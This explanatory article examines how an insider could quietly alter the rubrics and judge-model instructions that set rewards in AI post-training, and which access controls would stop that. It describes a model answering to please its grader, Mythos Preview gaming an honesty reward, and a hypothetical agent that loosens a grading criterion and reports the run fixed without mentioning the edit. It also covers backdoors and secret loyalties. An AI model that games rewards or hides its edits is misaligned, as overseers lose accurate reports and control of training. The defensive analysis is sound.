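# Insider Changes to the Grading Instructions Used in AI Training

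## How written grading instructions become a model's reward

Companies that build AI chatbots and agents train them in two broad stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behavior, including what it helps with, how long its answers run, and what it declines to do. In much of post-training, the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can score answers to a mathematics problem with a known result. No such program exists for medical advice or essays, so developers often use a second language model, called the judge model, to score them. The grading instructions specify what the judge model should reward, and they are written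 in ordinary prose that a person can open and edit.

An employee with access to the grading instructions could in principle change what a model learns to favour without editing the model directly. Five conditions must hold for such an edit to change the model's values. One person must be able to make the edit alone, the company's records must not expose it, and the judge model must still pass its routine checks. Training must also make the change more than a surface habit, and nobody must discover it by examining the finished model. All five depend on how written instructions change the model's weights.

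### From a sentence to a number

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, describes one complete training loop. The researchers collected about 20,000 medical prompts and had the model in training write 16 answers to each. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each answer using a rubric, meaning grading instructions written as a list of criteria, often weighted by importance. The judge's verdict determined the reward, the single number that training pushes the model to increase. An algorithm then updated the weights of the model in training, and the slightly changed model answered the next batch of prompts.

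The judge model receives its instructions through a template, a fixed text with blanks that software fills in for every answer. *CARE* (2026), a post-training method built on evolving rubrics, includes its template in full. Its three blanks hold the user's request, the model's answer and the list of criteria. The fixed text assigns the judge model a role and instructs it to reason about each criterion before marking it 0 or 1, and to ignore length, formatting and politeness. The line about politeness applies to every answer that passes through the template, while a criterion in the rubric for one prompt affects the answers to that prompt.

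Some judge models compare two answers instead of scoring one. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, write such a judge as a function:

label = J(prompt, answer 1, answer 2 | rubric)

The vertical bar means "given". The output is a preference label, a record of which answer the judge model, J, ranked higher. J's weights are fixed, so once the prompt and the two answers are also fixed, an editor can change the label only by changing the rubric. This is why Ding and colleagues could run experiments that changed only the rubric.

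Where the judge model scores answers one at a time, the usual arithmetic is a weighted average. Gunjal and colleagues give it as:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is that criterion's weight. Every criterion had one of four labels, each with a weight set by hand: Essential (1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) and Pitfall (0.9). The same four weights applied to every prompt in that version of the experiment.

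*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant in which bad features carry negative weights and an answer earns credit for avoiding them. For example, a rubric might weight naming a drug interaction at +5, advising when to see a doctor at +3, and stating a wrong dose at −2. An answer that names the interaction, omits the advice, and avoids the wrong dose would earn (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

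The weights can also be words. In another version of their experiment, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge model the whole rubric, with words such as "Essential" attached to the criteria, and asked for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This version performed best overall. However, the judge model does the weighing internally, where nobody can check the sum, and the choice of adjective affects the rating as a decimal weight does in the formula.

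### Two answers, two sets of weights

Suppose a rubric has two criteria, accuracy and brevity, and the judge model scores each from 0 to 10. Answer A is accurate but long, so it gets 9 for accuracy and 3 for brevity. Answer B is short but less accurate, so it gets 6 for accuracy and 9 for brevity.

| Weight on accuracy / brevity | Answer A | Answer B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 6.3 + 0.9 = 7.2 | 4.2 + 2.7 = 6.9 | A |
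| 0.6 / 0.4 | 5.4 + 1.2 = 6.6 | 3.6 + 3.6 = 7.2 | B |

The judge model's assessment of each answer is the same in both rows. Moving 0.1 from one weight to the other reverses the training signal because these two answers tie when accuracy carries two-thirds of the weight. If one answer were both more accurate and shorter, it would win under any positive weights. A change in weights can therefore change the winner only when each answer is better on a different quality.

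### From a number to a change of weights

Reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers the model wrote for the same prompt. With the first set of weights, A and B average 7.05, so A is 0.15 above the average and B is 0.15 below. The algorithm therefore makes A, and text like it, more probable. With the second set, the average is 6.9 and A is 0.3 below it, so the algorithm makes A less probable and B more probable. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which in its standard form also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group, so a small difference in reward can change the model as much as a large one.

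Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, sets out its own version in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). For each prompt the model writes several answers, and training minimises the average over those answers of:

(reward − average reward − τ · log[new probability / old probability])²

The bracket equals zero when the ratio of new to old probability is exp((reward − average reward) / τ). Answers with above-average rewards therefore become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. A larger τ makes the model change less for a given difference in reward.

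In the basic loop, the trained model receives only the number, not the rubric or the judge model's reasons. It has to learn, over many thousands of answers, which features tend to raise the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader rewards, without any special prompting. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata shows a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

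Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from preference labels instead of scores. In the older procedure, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, developers use preference data to train a separate reward model and then train the language model against it. DPO drops the separate model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, reduces the task to a simple loss on pairs of answers:

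loss = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer])

Each log-ratio compares an answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under a frozen reference copy, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss falls as the preferred answer's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's.

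The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) walks through, starts from the fact that the best possible model for a given reward assigns each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward / β). Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels when one subtracts one answer from another. (The same rearrangement gives auditors a way to estimate a reward from a trained model.)

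In the worked example, DPO receives "A over B" under the first weights and "B over A" under the second. The training pairs omit the margins, 0.3 and 0.6, so a narrow reversal in the judge model's scores produces the same pair as a large one.

A third, cruder route involves no reward in the strict sense. To teach Kimi K2 to use software tools, Moonshot AI generated many simulated sessions, had a judge model check each against a rubric, and trained Kimi K2 to imitate only the sessions that passed. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes this as a quality filter, and the rubric also determines which behaviour the model learns to copy.

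### Other texts that shape a model

Grading instructions affect a model's weights during training, before release, and the model being trained usually never reads them. Deleting them afterwards leaves the weights unchanged. They are easy to confuse with a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before each conversation once a model is in use. The model reads the system prompt directly, so its effects begin immediately and end when someone deletes it.

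A published constitution or model specification states how a developer wants its model to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and also trains them on it. A judge model may work from passages of such a document or from text that no outsider has seen. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of former commitments from its safety roadmap, allows the company to use unpublished "additional guidelines" and human preference labels as long as they are in line with the constitution.

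For a time Anthropic also compared a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards with the constitution. By October 2026 it had stopped making these comparisons routinely because they had found nothing that its existing reviews were missing. That result is reassuring about the samples examined, but without routine comparisons, readers cannot infer from the constitution what the company's judge models reward.

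Training data here means the prompts, answers and labels that the training algorithm uses. Graders follow the grading instructions to produce the labels. Someone who alters an instruction changes only one text, and the resulting labels all follow correctly from it, whereas altering labels directly leaves an altered record for each label changed.

### Constitutional AI and what followed

The method dates from December 2022, when *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. The researchers wrote 16 short principles in plain English. For each comparison, software filled a template with a conversation, a randomly chosen principle and two candidate answers marked (A) and (B). A judge model read the result, and the probabilities it gave the two letters became the preference label. This produced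 182,831 comparisons, or some 11,400 per principle on average. The researchers mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. One stated motive was to let developers change the objective faster, without collecting new human labels. When overtrained models became too harsh with users, the researchers rewrote principles to discourage over-reactive and accusatory answers, and behaviour seemed to improve. Editing the text was the intended way to change the model from the start, so an edit is not in itself a sign that anything is wrong. The researchers called their choice of principles "fairly ad hoc" and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

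Rubrics have since been used for much more than harmlessness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers use them in two ways. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no checkable answer, and in mathematics and similar subjects they supplement the check on the final answer, for instance by penalising bad reasoning that reaches a correct result. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several judge models during training and makes their disagreement part of the reward.

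Most of this work involves small open models, and shows what is possible more than what large developers do. Two company reports are better evidence of what large developers do. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot AI wrote down the values it wanted and made them part of the reward. Kimi K2 itself acts as the judge and ranks answers against three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics represent "the fundamental values of our AI assistant", prescriptive rubrics are meant to stop the model from gaming its reward, and the company's data team writes further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The judge has some freedom to weigh the rubrics against its own prior leanings, so the rubrics alone do not determine each ranking.

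The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further and, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), given up conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. It now trains on rubric-guided data, with the model in training acting as its own judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek considers it an advantage that this approach needs minimal human annotation, but that also leaves fewer human judgments to counteract a badly written rubric. Both companies' systems are exceptions to the usual separation between the trained model and the grading instructions, because the model reads the instructions when it acts as judge.

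Another model often writes the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on reference answers. They then compared sources of rubrics on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A model trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9%. The score was 32.0% when the rubrics were written without reference answers, and 23.9% when a judge model graded without a rubric. These results suggest that developers lose little by having a model write the rubrics, provided the process still draws on expert knowledge, such as reference answers.

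Some later papers generate the criteria automatically. For *RankBuffer* (2026), a DeepSeek model wrote three to five criteria per prompt before training, each with a weight from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept them fixed throughout. Software checked that the number of criteria and the weights were within bounds, but this did not test the criteria's content. *Rubricon* (2026) generates rubrics automatically and refines them over two rounds before training. It trained a model on 1,204 medical prompts and tested it against physicians' criteria on 500 others, and the results favoured the method. Specialists still write the criteria in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which reports substantial gains from modest amounts of training data.

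Even when a model writes thousands of rubrics, a person has usually written the prompt that asks for them and the template the judge model uses to apply them. Both documents are short, and each affects every reward in the run.

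## What counts as an insider, a quiet change and a shift in values

One person's edit to the grading instructions produces a hidden, lasting change in a model's values only if five premises are all true. Each premise would be false under particular circumstances.

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| One person can change the grading instructions alone | Software blocks every change until someone other than its author approves it, and no role can switch the block off |
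| The company's records do not expose the change | A tamper-evident record ties each training run to the exact text the judge model read, and someone compares that text with the approved version |
| The judge model still passes its routine checks | The checks include answers on which the old and new instructions give different verdicts |
| Training turns the change into a shift in values | The effect stays within the graded tasks, needs prompting to appear, or disappears in later training |
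| Nobody finds the shift by examining the finished model | Auditors who do not know what to look for reliably find shifts of that size |

A defender needs to make only one of these five premises false. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the rest, all five would be true about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the premises are not independent. An administrator who can bypass the approval step may also be able to edit the log, so the first two premises tend to be true or false together. Other premises make each other less likely. An edit mild enough to pass the judge model's checks probably gives the model being trained less to learn from, and a shift broad enough to count as a change of values gives auditors more places to notice it.

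Loose definitions can make the argument look stronger or weaker than it is. If any odd habit counts as a value shift, the fourth premise is almost always true. If only saboteurs count as insiders, the first premise leaves out most of the people who could make the edit.

### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions of an insider depend on access, and few require bad intent. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. It defines an insider threat as the potential for such a person to do harm through malice, complacency or accident. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), from Carnegie Mellon University, uses nearly the same definition and reserves "insider risk" for the likelihood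 and impact of the threat. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) reviewed the literature before revising its own terms and also found that most definitions of an insider mention access and leave out malice.

The Carnegie Mellon guide draws on more than 3,000 incidents, all of which ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. These incidents cannot include an edit that nobody noticed, so they are weak evidence of how often quiet changes happen.

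A malicious insider knows that the edit is wrong and makes it anyway. CISA lists personal gain and grievance as the usual motives. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds ideology, which seems especially relevant to grading instructions because they define good behaviour.

CISA divides carelessness by insiders into negligence and accidents. A negligent employee knows the rules but ignores them, for instance by skipping review to meet a deadline. An employee who loads last month's rubric by mistake has had an accident. Either could change a model as much as a saboteur could, but neither has a reason to hide the change, so it is more likely to show up in ordinary records.

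Some insiders act for an outsider. CISA calls this collusion and mostly uses the term for cases where criminals recruit staff for fraud, theft or espionage. A foreign intelligence service that recruits or threatens an engineer fits the same pattern. A coerced employee may bear the company no ill will, so a programme that looks for resentful staff could easily miss them.

A stolen account is a borderline case. An outsider using an engineer's password has no authorised access, so they fall outside CISA's definition, but the company's systems record an ordinary edit by that engineer. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-security company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials it is "incredibly difficult" to distinguish malice, a mistake and a compromised account (*Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*).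 Two-person approval helps even when no one can tell which it is, because the thief needs a second account.

Senior executives also have authorised access, and can sometimes overrule the people who are supposed to check them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, says that the greatest risk of models being made secretly loyal to someone comes from leaders within AI projects. In its scenario, a chief executive has replaced human staff with obedient AI systems, so no employee is left to object when the executive orders those systems to build the secret loyalty into the next generation.

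AI agents with staff permissions may also count as insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reduces insider risk to authorised access plus actions that can do damage, intended or not. An agent that can commit changes to a training repository meets both conditions. Most official definitions still refer to "a person" or "personnel". CISA revised its guide in September 2026, but the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Booth would go further and count AI agents as insiders.

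In a training pipeline, the risk from AI models differs from the risk from human insiders more than the memo suggests. The memo, which is about government deployments, calls the two "functionally indistinguishable." *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on hidden goals in AI systems, points out that penalties can deter a person with a career and freedom to lose, but not a training process that has produced an unwanted goal by accident. Companies therefore have to rely more on permissions and monitoring for agents than for employees.

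### Integrity, and what makes a change quiet

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (who can read something) from integrity (whether anyone has tampered with it). Copying a company's rubrics breaches confidentiality but does not change the model. Editing them breaches integrity, and tools that look for outgoing data will not detect it because nothing has to leave the company.

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. They argue that companies and governments neglect it. Companies already work to keep their systems running because outages cost money, and the research organisation RAND has at least produced a framework for keeping model weights confidential. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity.

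The "or" in their definition matters because a change can be authorised but secret, or open but unauthorised. A change to grading instructions is quiet when nobody with the power to refuse it, apart from its author, knows both that it took effect and what it does. An unread log entry does not make a change less quiet, nor does a truthful but uninformative description such as "minor wording update".

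An edited rubric closely resembles what Banerjee and Aarne call an algorithm degradation attack, in which someone makes a data filter less accurate so that poisoned data gets through. They recommend requiring several people to authorise each update to a filter and recording the update in tamper-proof logs. They also recommend canary tests, in which the company plants known bad samples and checks that the filter catches them. All three measures would also apply to a judge model, and they correspond to the first three premises.

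Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states first among potential attackers because they have the motive, the money and a record of similar operations. They rate insiders as moderately likely to attack, since legitimate access makes success easier but the threat of prosecution deters them. That threat may be weaker than it seems, because as far as they know, no court has tested whether the main US computer-crime statute covers an authorised employee who subverts a model. They also consider terrorist groups moderately likely to try, though less likely than states to succeed, and they set aside ordinary cybercriminals because corrupting a model pays less than ransomware. They list misaligned AI agents but don't give them a comparable rating. They thought that models at the time probably couldn't tamper with a successor's training, but expected that to change soon.

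This ranking matters less for grading instructions. Anyone can post poisoned text on the public internet and hope a company collects it for pretraining. Most post-training material is private, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that attacking it generally takes internal access. A state that wanted to alter a rubric would therefore have to recruit an employee, steal an account or break into the company's systems. In the first two cases the edit looks like an employee's work, and the same controls apply whoever is behind it.

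Banerjee and Aarne single out two groups within the company. The first is executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review that might catch them. According to the report, the temptation will be greatest if AI capabilities jump suddenly. It cites Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents for concentrated power without accountability, but all three frauds involved several people, so they are weak evidence about one person acting alone. The second group is junior researchers and engineers, who work directly with training pipelines and data and attract less attention than executives. The case for worrying that junior staff could alter a rubric unnoticed seems at least as strong, because an executive who has never touched the training code would stand out in the log.

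The mix of insiders may change as AI takes over more of the work. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that executives and technical leads will be among the last to have their jobs automated, so they will keep their access after most engineers have lost theirs.

### Three tests for a value shift

Researchers usually measure a model's values through its answers to contested questions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, wrote 550 such questions on 11 topics, based on prompts from people in 75 countries, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic is the average of those probabilities, and drift is the difference between two checkpoints:

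drift = average probability of a stance at the later checkpoint − the same average at the earlier one

In one run, a small Llama model learned to imitate real chatbot conversations, and its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. But the conversations came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and the model may simply have copied that habit. A change in stance on direct questions is therefore too weak a standard for the fourth premise, and three further tests make it stricter.

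A shift in values must show up outside the graded tasks. Suppose an edit leads a judge model to give higher scores to cautious answers about money. If the model trained on those scores becomes cautious only about money, it has learned only the task it was graded on. If it also becomes cautious when someone asks about changing careers or learning to climb, the effect has spread beyond that task.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built this separation into their experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They trained three open models on survey questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the share of training answers that matched each group's majority. They then tested the models on reworded versions of the training questions and on questions the training had not covered. Their score is the number of answers matching the first group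 divided by the number matching either group, so a model whose answers match Democrats on 60 questions and Republicans on 20 scores 0.75. On the uncovered questions, the models' answers shifted toward the training data, though less than on the covered ones. This is a modest form of spread, since both sets of questions came from the same survey and divided the same groups.

A shift in values must also appear without prompting. In the example above, the model would add warnings to a holiday plan when nobody had mentioned risk. Survey questions cannot show this, because they ask for the opinion directly. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer. They trained smaller student models on a teacher model's output for ordinary tasks, and the students picked up the teacher's preferences although the material contained no explicit opinion questions. The teacher's everyday answers must have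 carried those preferences, even if a reader might not have noticed them.

Finally, the shift must survive the further training the developer would have done anyway. Liu and colleagues started from 11 copies of a Llama model whose preferences ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of imitation training on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to an even split between the parties. Direct preference optimisation on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and undoing an extreme preference took data in which a clear majority of answers favoured the other party. For certain copies, some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore the balance with any mixture. A shift that more imitation training would remove might therefore last if the company finishes with preference training instead.

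These models have about 8 billion parameters and answer multiple-choice questions, whereas a frontier developer's later training is longer and more varied. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* notes that an edit near the end of training is followed by less training that could undo it. But companies keep updating released models, so an insider cannot count on any stage being the last.

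Bhatia and colleagues give a reason to doubt the fourth premise. In their experiments, imitation training set most of a model's values, and preference training on a standard dataset usually changed them little because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. There were exceptions, including one method that raised support on climate change by 0.27. Preference training did change the model's values when the researchers made the two sets of answers differ clearly in values. Many rubric edits, such as one that rewards shorter answers, would not create such a difference. But some developers use rubrics to choose which examples a model imitates, as Moonshot AI did when it taught Kimi K2 to use tools, and imitation training is the stage at which values moved most in the experiments.

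A change can meet all three tests even if the model ends up with values the editor didn't intend. For example, an editor who tries to make a model more patriotic but makes it more deferential to authority in general has still shifted its values.

### Lost capability, bias, backdoors and loyalties

A value shift can leave a model as capable as before. Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" for attacks that make a model less competent, and consider them relatively easy to detect with benchmarks. Bhatia and colleagues ran standard benchmarks during imitation training and saw no decline, even though the models' stances changed. Good benchmark results are therefore not evidence that a model's values have stayed the same.

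Political bias is a model's political lean at a given moment, whatever its source, and it may come entirely from pretraining. A value shift is a difference between a model trained under the approved instructions and one trained under the altered text, so detecting it requires a baseline. The two can overlap, since an edit might produce a political lean that passes all three tests. Banerjee and Aarne consider a political lean the least worrying kind of subversion because evaluators can find it by asking about politics repeatedly, though they concede that people disagree about what neutral answers would look like. Shifts on subjects that nobody thinks to ask about would be harder to find.

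A backdoor fails the second test because the behaviour appears only when its trigger is present. The model looks normal to an evaluator who never happens to use the trigger.

Secret loyalties are the most elaborate of these possibilities. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. "Secret loyalty" usually implies that someone planted the loyalty on purpose, but *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* also allows for accidental loyalties. It suggests that xAI's Grok may have shown something similar when it looked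 up Elon Musk's views before answering.

The position paper's main contribution is to treat loyalties as a separate problem for defenders. Kwon explains the reasoning more fully in an essay, *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. Someone planting a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the behaviour in advance, such as writing vulnerable code whenever a prompt mentions a certain year. A loyalty specifies only a goal, so the model has to represent who the principal is and what they want, recognise an opportunity, judge the risk of detection and choose an action. Some established detection methods search for the shortcut that a fixed trigger leaves in a model, which a loyal model may not have.

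Kwon also sees advantages for the defender. Possible triggers are practically unlimited, but only a limited number of people and organisations are plausible principals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number at about 25 high-priority candidates, or between 500 and 2,000 counting every technical insider. Kwon acknowledges that each candidate takes far more work to test than a trigger does. A loyalty probably also takes more training data to instil than a backdoor, which gives filters more to catch. For backdoors, 250 documents have been enough in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

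The same essay on secretly loyal AIs, using a diagram from Kwon and colleagues, classifies loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. A loyalty that activates in one situation and produces one fixed action is hard to tell from a backdoor with a beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with roughly this kind of loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

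These advantages carry over only partly to grading instructions. A filter can inspect poisoned documents one at a time, but it has little to catch when an altered instruction leaves the prompts and answers ordinary. And many value shifts have no principal, so the auditor has no list of names to check. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* considers it unlikely that anyone would plant an ideology, because few people both hold a deeply unpopular one and have access to the pipeline. That argument is persuasive for extremist worldviews, but much less so for a moderate ethical or political preference that many employees might sincerely share.

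A full loyalty is also harder for an insider to install. According to the essay on secretly loyal AIs, an individual researcher probably couldn't do it without substantial help from AI. A simple change of emphasis is the most plausible of the outcomes a lone editor might aim for.

### Hard cases

Suppose a judge model rewards padded answers, and an engineer corrects its instruction without asking anyone. If the engineer knew that the company requires review, CISA would call this negligence. The change is unauthorised, and it remains quiet until someone who can reject it reads the log. It may well improve the model. Anthropic's researchers made similar corrections openly when they rewrote principles that had produced harsh answers. The unreviewed fix still counts because it shows that one person can change what the company trains for, and someone could make a harmful edit the same way.

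A director who approves their own edit may not be breaking any rule. If company policy gives the director the final say, the change is authorised, and only the "secret" half of Banerjee and Aarne's definition can apply. Requiring two-person approval prevents this only if the software blocks authors from approving their own edits, whatever their rank. Even then, a director could ask a subordinate to approve the edit, which provides little protection if the subordinate cannot safely refuse.

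A company might announce that its model will decline a category of requests, despite objections from many employees and users. The new rubrics could change the model's values a great deal and pass all three tests. They would not breach anyone's trust in the records, because the change is neither secret nor unauthorised. Kwon and colleagues say that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company states openly in its model specification. The same goes for unpopular policies. The case is harder when the private rubric goes further than the announcement. If the leadership approved the extra part, the company has misled its users, even though no insider has deceived the company.

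The last case is an AI agent assigned to fix a stalled training run. It finds that almost no answers satisfy one criterion, loosens the criterion, and reports that the run is fixed. Nothing suggests bad intent, and the agent had permission to write to the file, but that permission did not give it authority to change what the company trains for. The edit is therefore unauthorised, and it is also quiet because the report omits it. The log should name both the agent and the employee who assigned the task, and someone other than that employee should approve the change. Another copy of the same model would make a poor approver because, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* observes, if someone has planted a loyalty in one copy, the others probably share it.

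## Whether one person can change grading instructions alone

There is no well-documented public case of an employee secretly changing the grading instructions used to train a model. The closest recorded incidents are two unapproved edits to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and alleged sabotage by an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. These incidents give some idea of how easily one person can change a file that shapes a model.

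### Two edits to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI kept public. The line told the chatbot to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin's explanation that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that the system was working as it should, since the public prompt had exposed the edit. He was only partly right about the system, because users could catch the edit only after it went live and nothing had stopped one employee from making it.

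The second edit took effect on May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. That day Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted in full, xAI called the edit an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said that whoever made the edit had circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), xAI made fixes the same day and gave its explanation nearly two days after the edit.

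xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers. It did not name the person or explain how they got past the review, so the motive is unknown. A political stunt, a grievance and a botched experiment would all fit. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Associated Press that someone had apparently hard-coded the response and, by mistake, made it appear far more often than intended.

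In February, the employee does not seem to have needed anyone's approval. By May, xAI had a review process, but someone bypassed it. This difference doesn't matter for the first premise, because a review that one employee can bypass does not prevent that employee from acting alone. Of xAI's three remedies, only the additional checks address this problem. The other two, publishing the prompts and monitoring the answers, help people notice a bad edit sooner.

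### The ByteDance intern

Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* describes an internal memo that accuses an intern of tampering with code in June and July 2024. The intern allegedly did so out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources, and seriously disrupted model training in a research project. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university.

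The public heard about it in October through posts on Chinese social media. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports claims that the intern had injected code into a cluster of processors, caused up to $10 million in damage, and attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but said the rumours about the losses and the involvement of 8,000 processors were "seriously exaggerated". It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models.

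In November ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), an unusually large sum to demand from an intern (Mo and Goh, 2024). It also wanted a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The intern did not immediately respond to Mo and Goh's messages, and the account of what happened comes almost entirely from the company.

If that account is right, a junior person interfered with model training for weeks. This is better evidence for the first premise than the Grok edits, which did not involve training. But the incident took place in a research project, where controls are often looser, so it is weak evidence of who could alter a production run. The alleged aim was also to make training fail, and engineers investigate failed runs, whereas a run with altered grading instructions may finish normally.

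An arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 involved an engineer accused, according to TechSpot, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. That would be a breach of confidentiality, so the case is not a further example. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty.

### What carries over to training

Users noticed both Grok edits quickly, and xAI could undo them by restoring the prompt. An edit to grading instructions is harder to reverse because training with the edited instructions changes the model's weights. The developer has to return to a checkpoint saved before the edit and repeat the training from there.

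Anthropic has rolled back training for a different reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run in February 2026 for a model called Mythos Preview. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Relatively little training was lost because the behaviour was conspicuous and staff noticed it early. A developer who found an altered instruction only after release might have to repeat most of post-training.

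The Grok edits therefore support only the narrow claim that one person at a leading AI company with a review rule could still change a text that influenced millions of answers. They don't establish whether the same person could have changed xAI's grading instructions, since a company may protect its training files more or less strictly than its prompts. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that post-training data generally gets less vetting than pretraining data. They argue that companies know outsiders try to poison the public web but may underestimate the risk from their own staff. They present this as likely, but have no survey of company practice to support it.

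### Five access controls

The defences come from ordinary software security. Suppose a company keeps its judge template, rubrics and the prompt that generates new rubrics in a shared repository, and a program called a launcher starts each training run.

Under least privilege, each account can do only what its owner's work requires. The company lists every text and setting that affects the reward, including the criteria, their weights and the choice of judge model. It decides which roles need to edit each item and removes everyone else's right to do so. Where possible, it makes the remaining rights temporary, so an employee requests access, gives a reason, and loses access when the job is done. Anthropic's public history of its safety policy (2026) includes plans of this kind for model weights, dating from October 2024. Access would require a hardware key, a written justification and another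 employee's approval.

If 400 accounts can edit the rubrics but only 12 people need to, revoking the other 388 accounts' edit access removes most of the accounts a thief could use and most of the opportunities for accidents. It also keeps an intern on another team who has a grievance from changing the rubrics. The remaining 12 people can still edit them as freely as before, and they are the people best able to write a plausible criterion.

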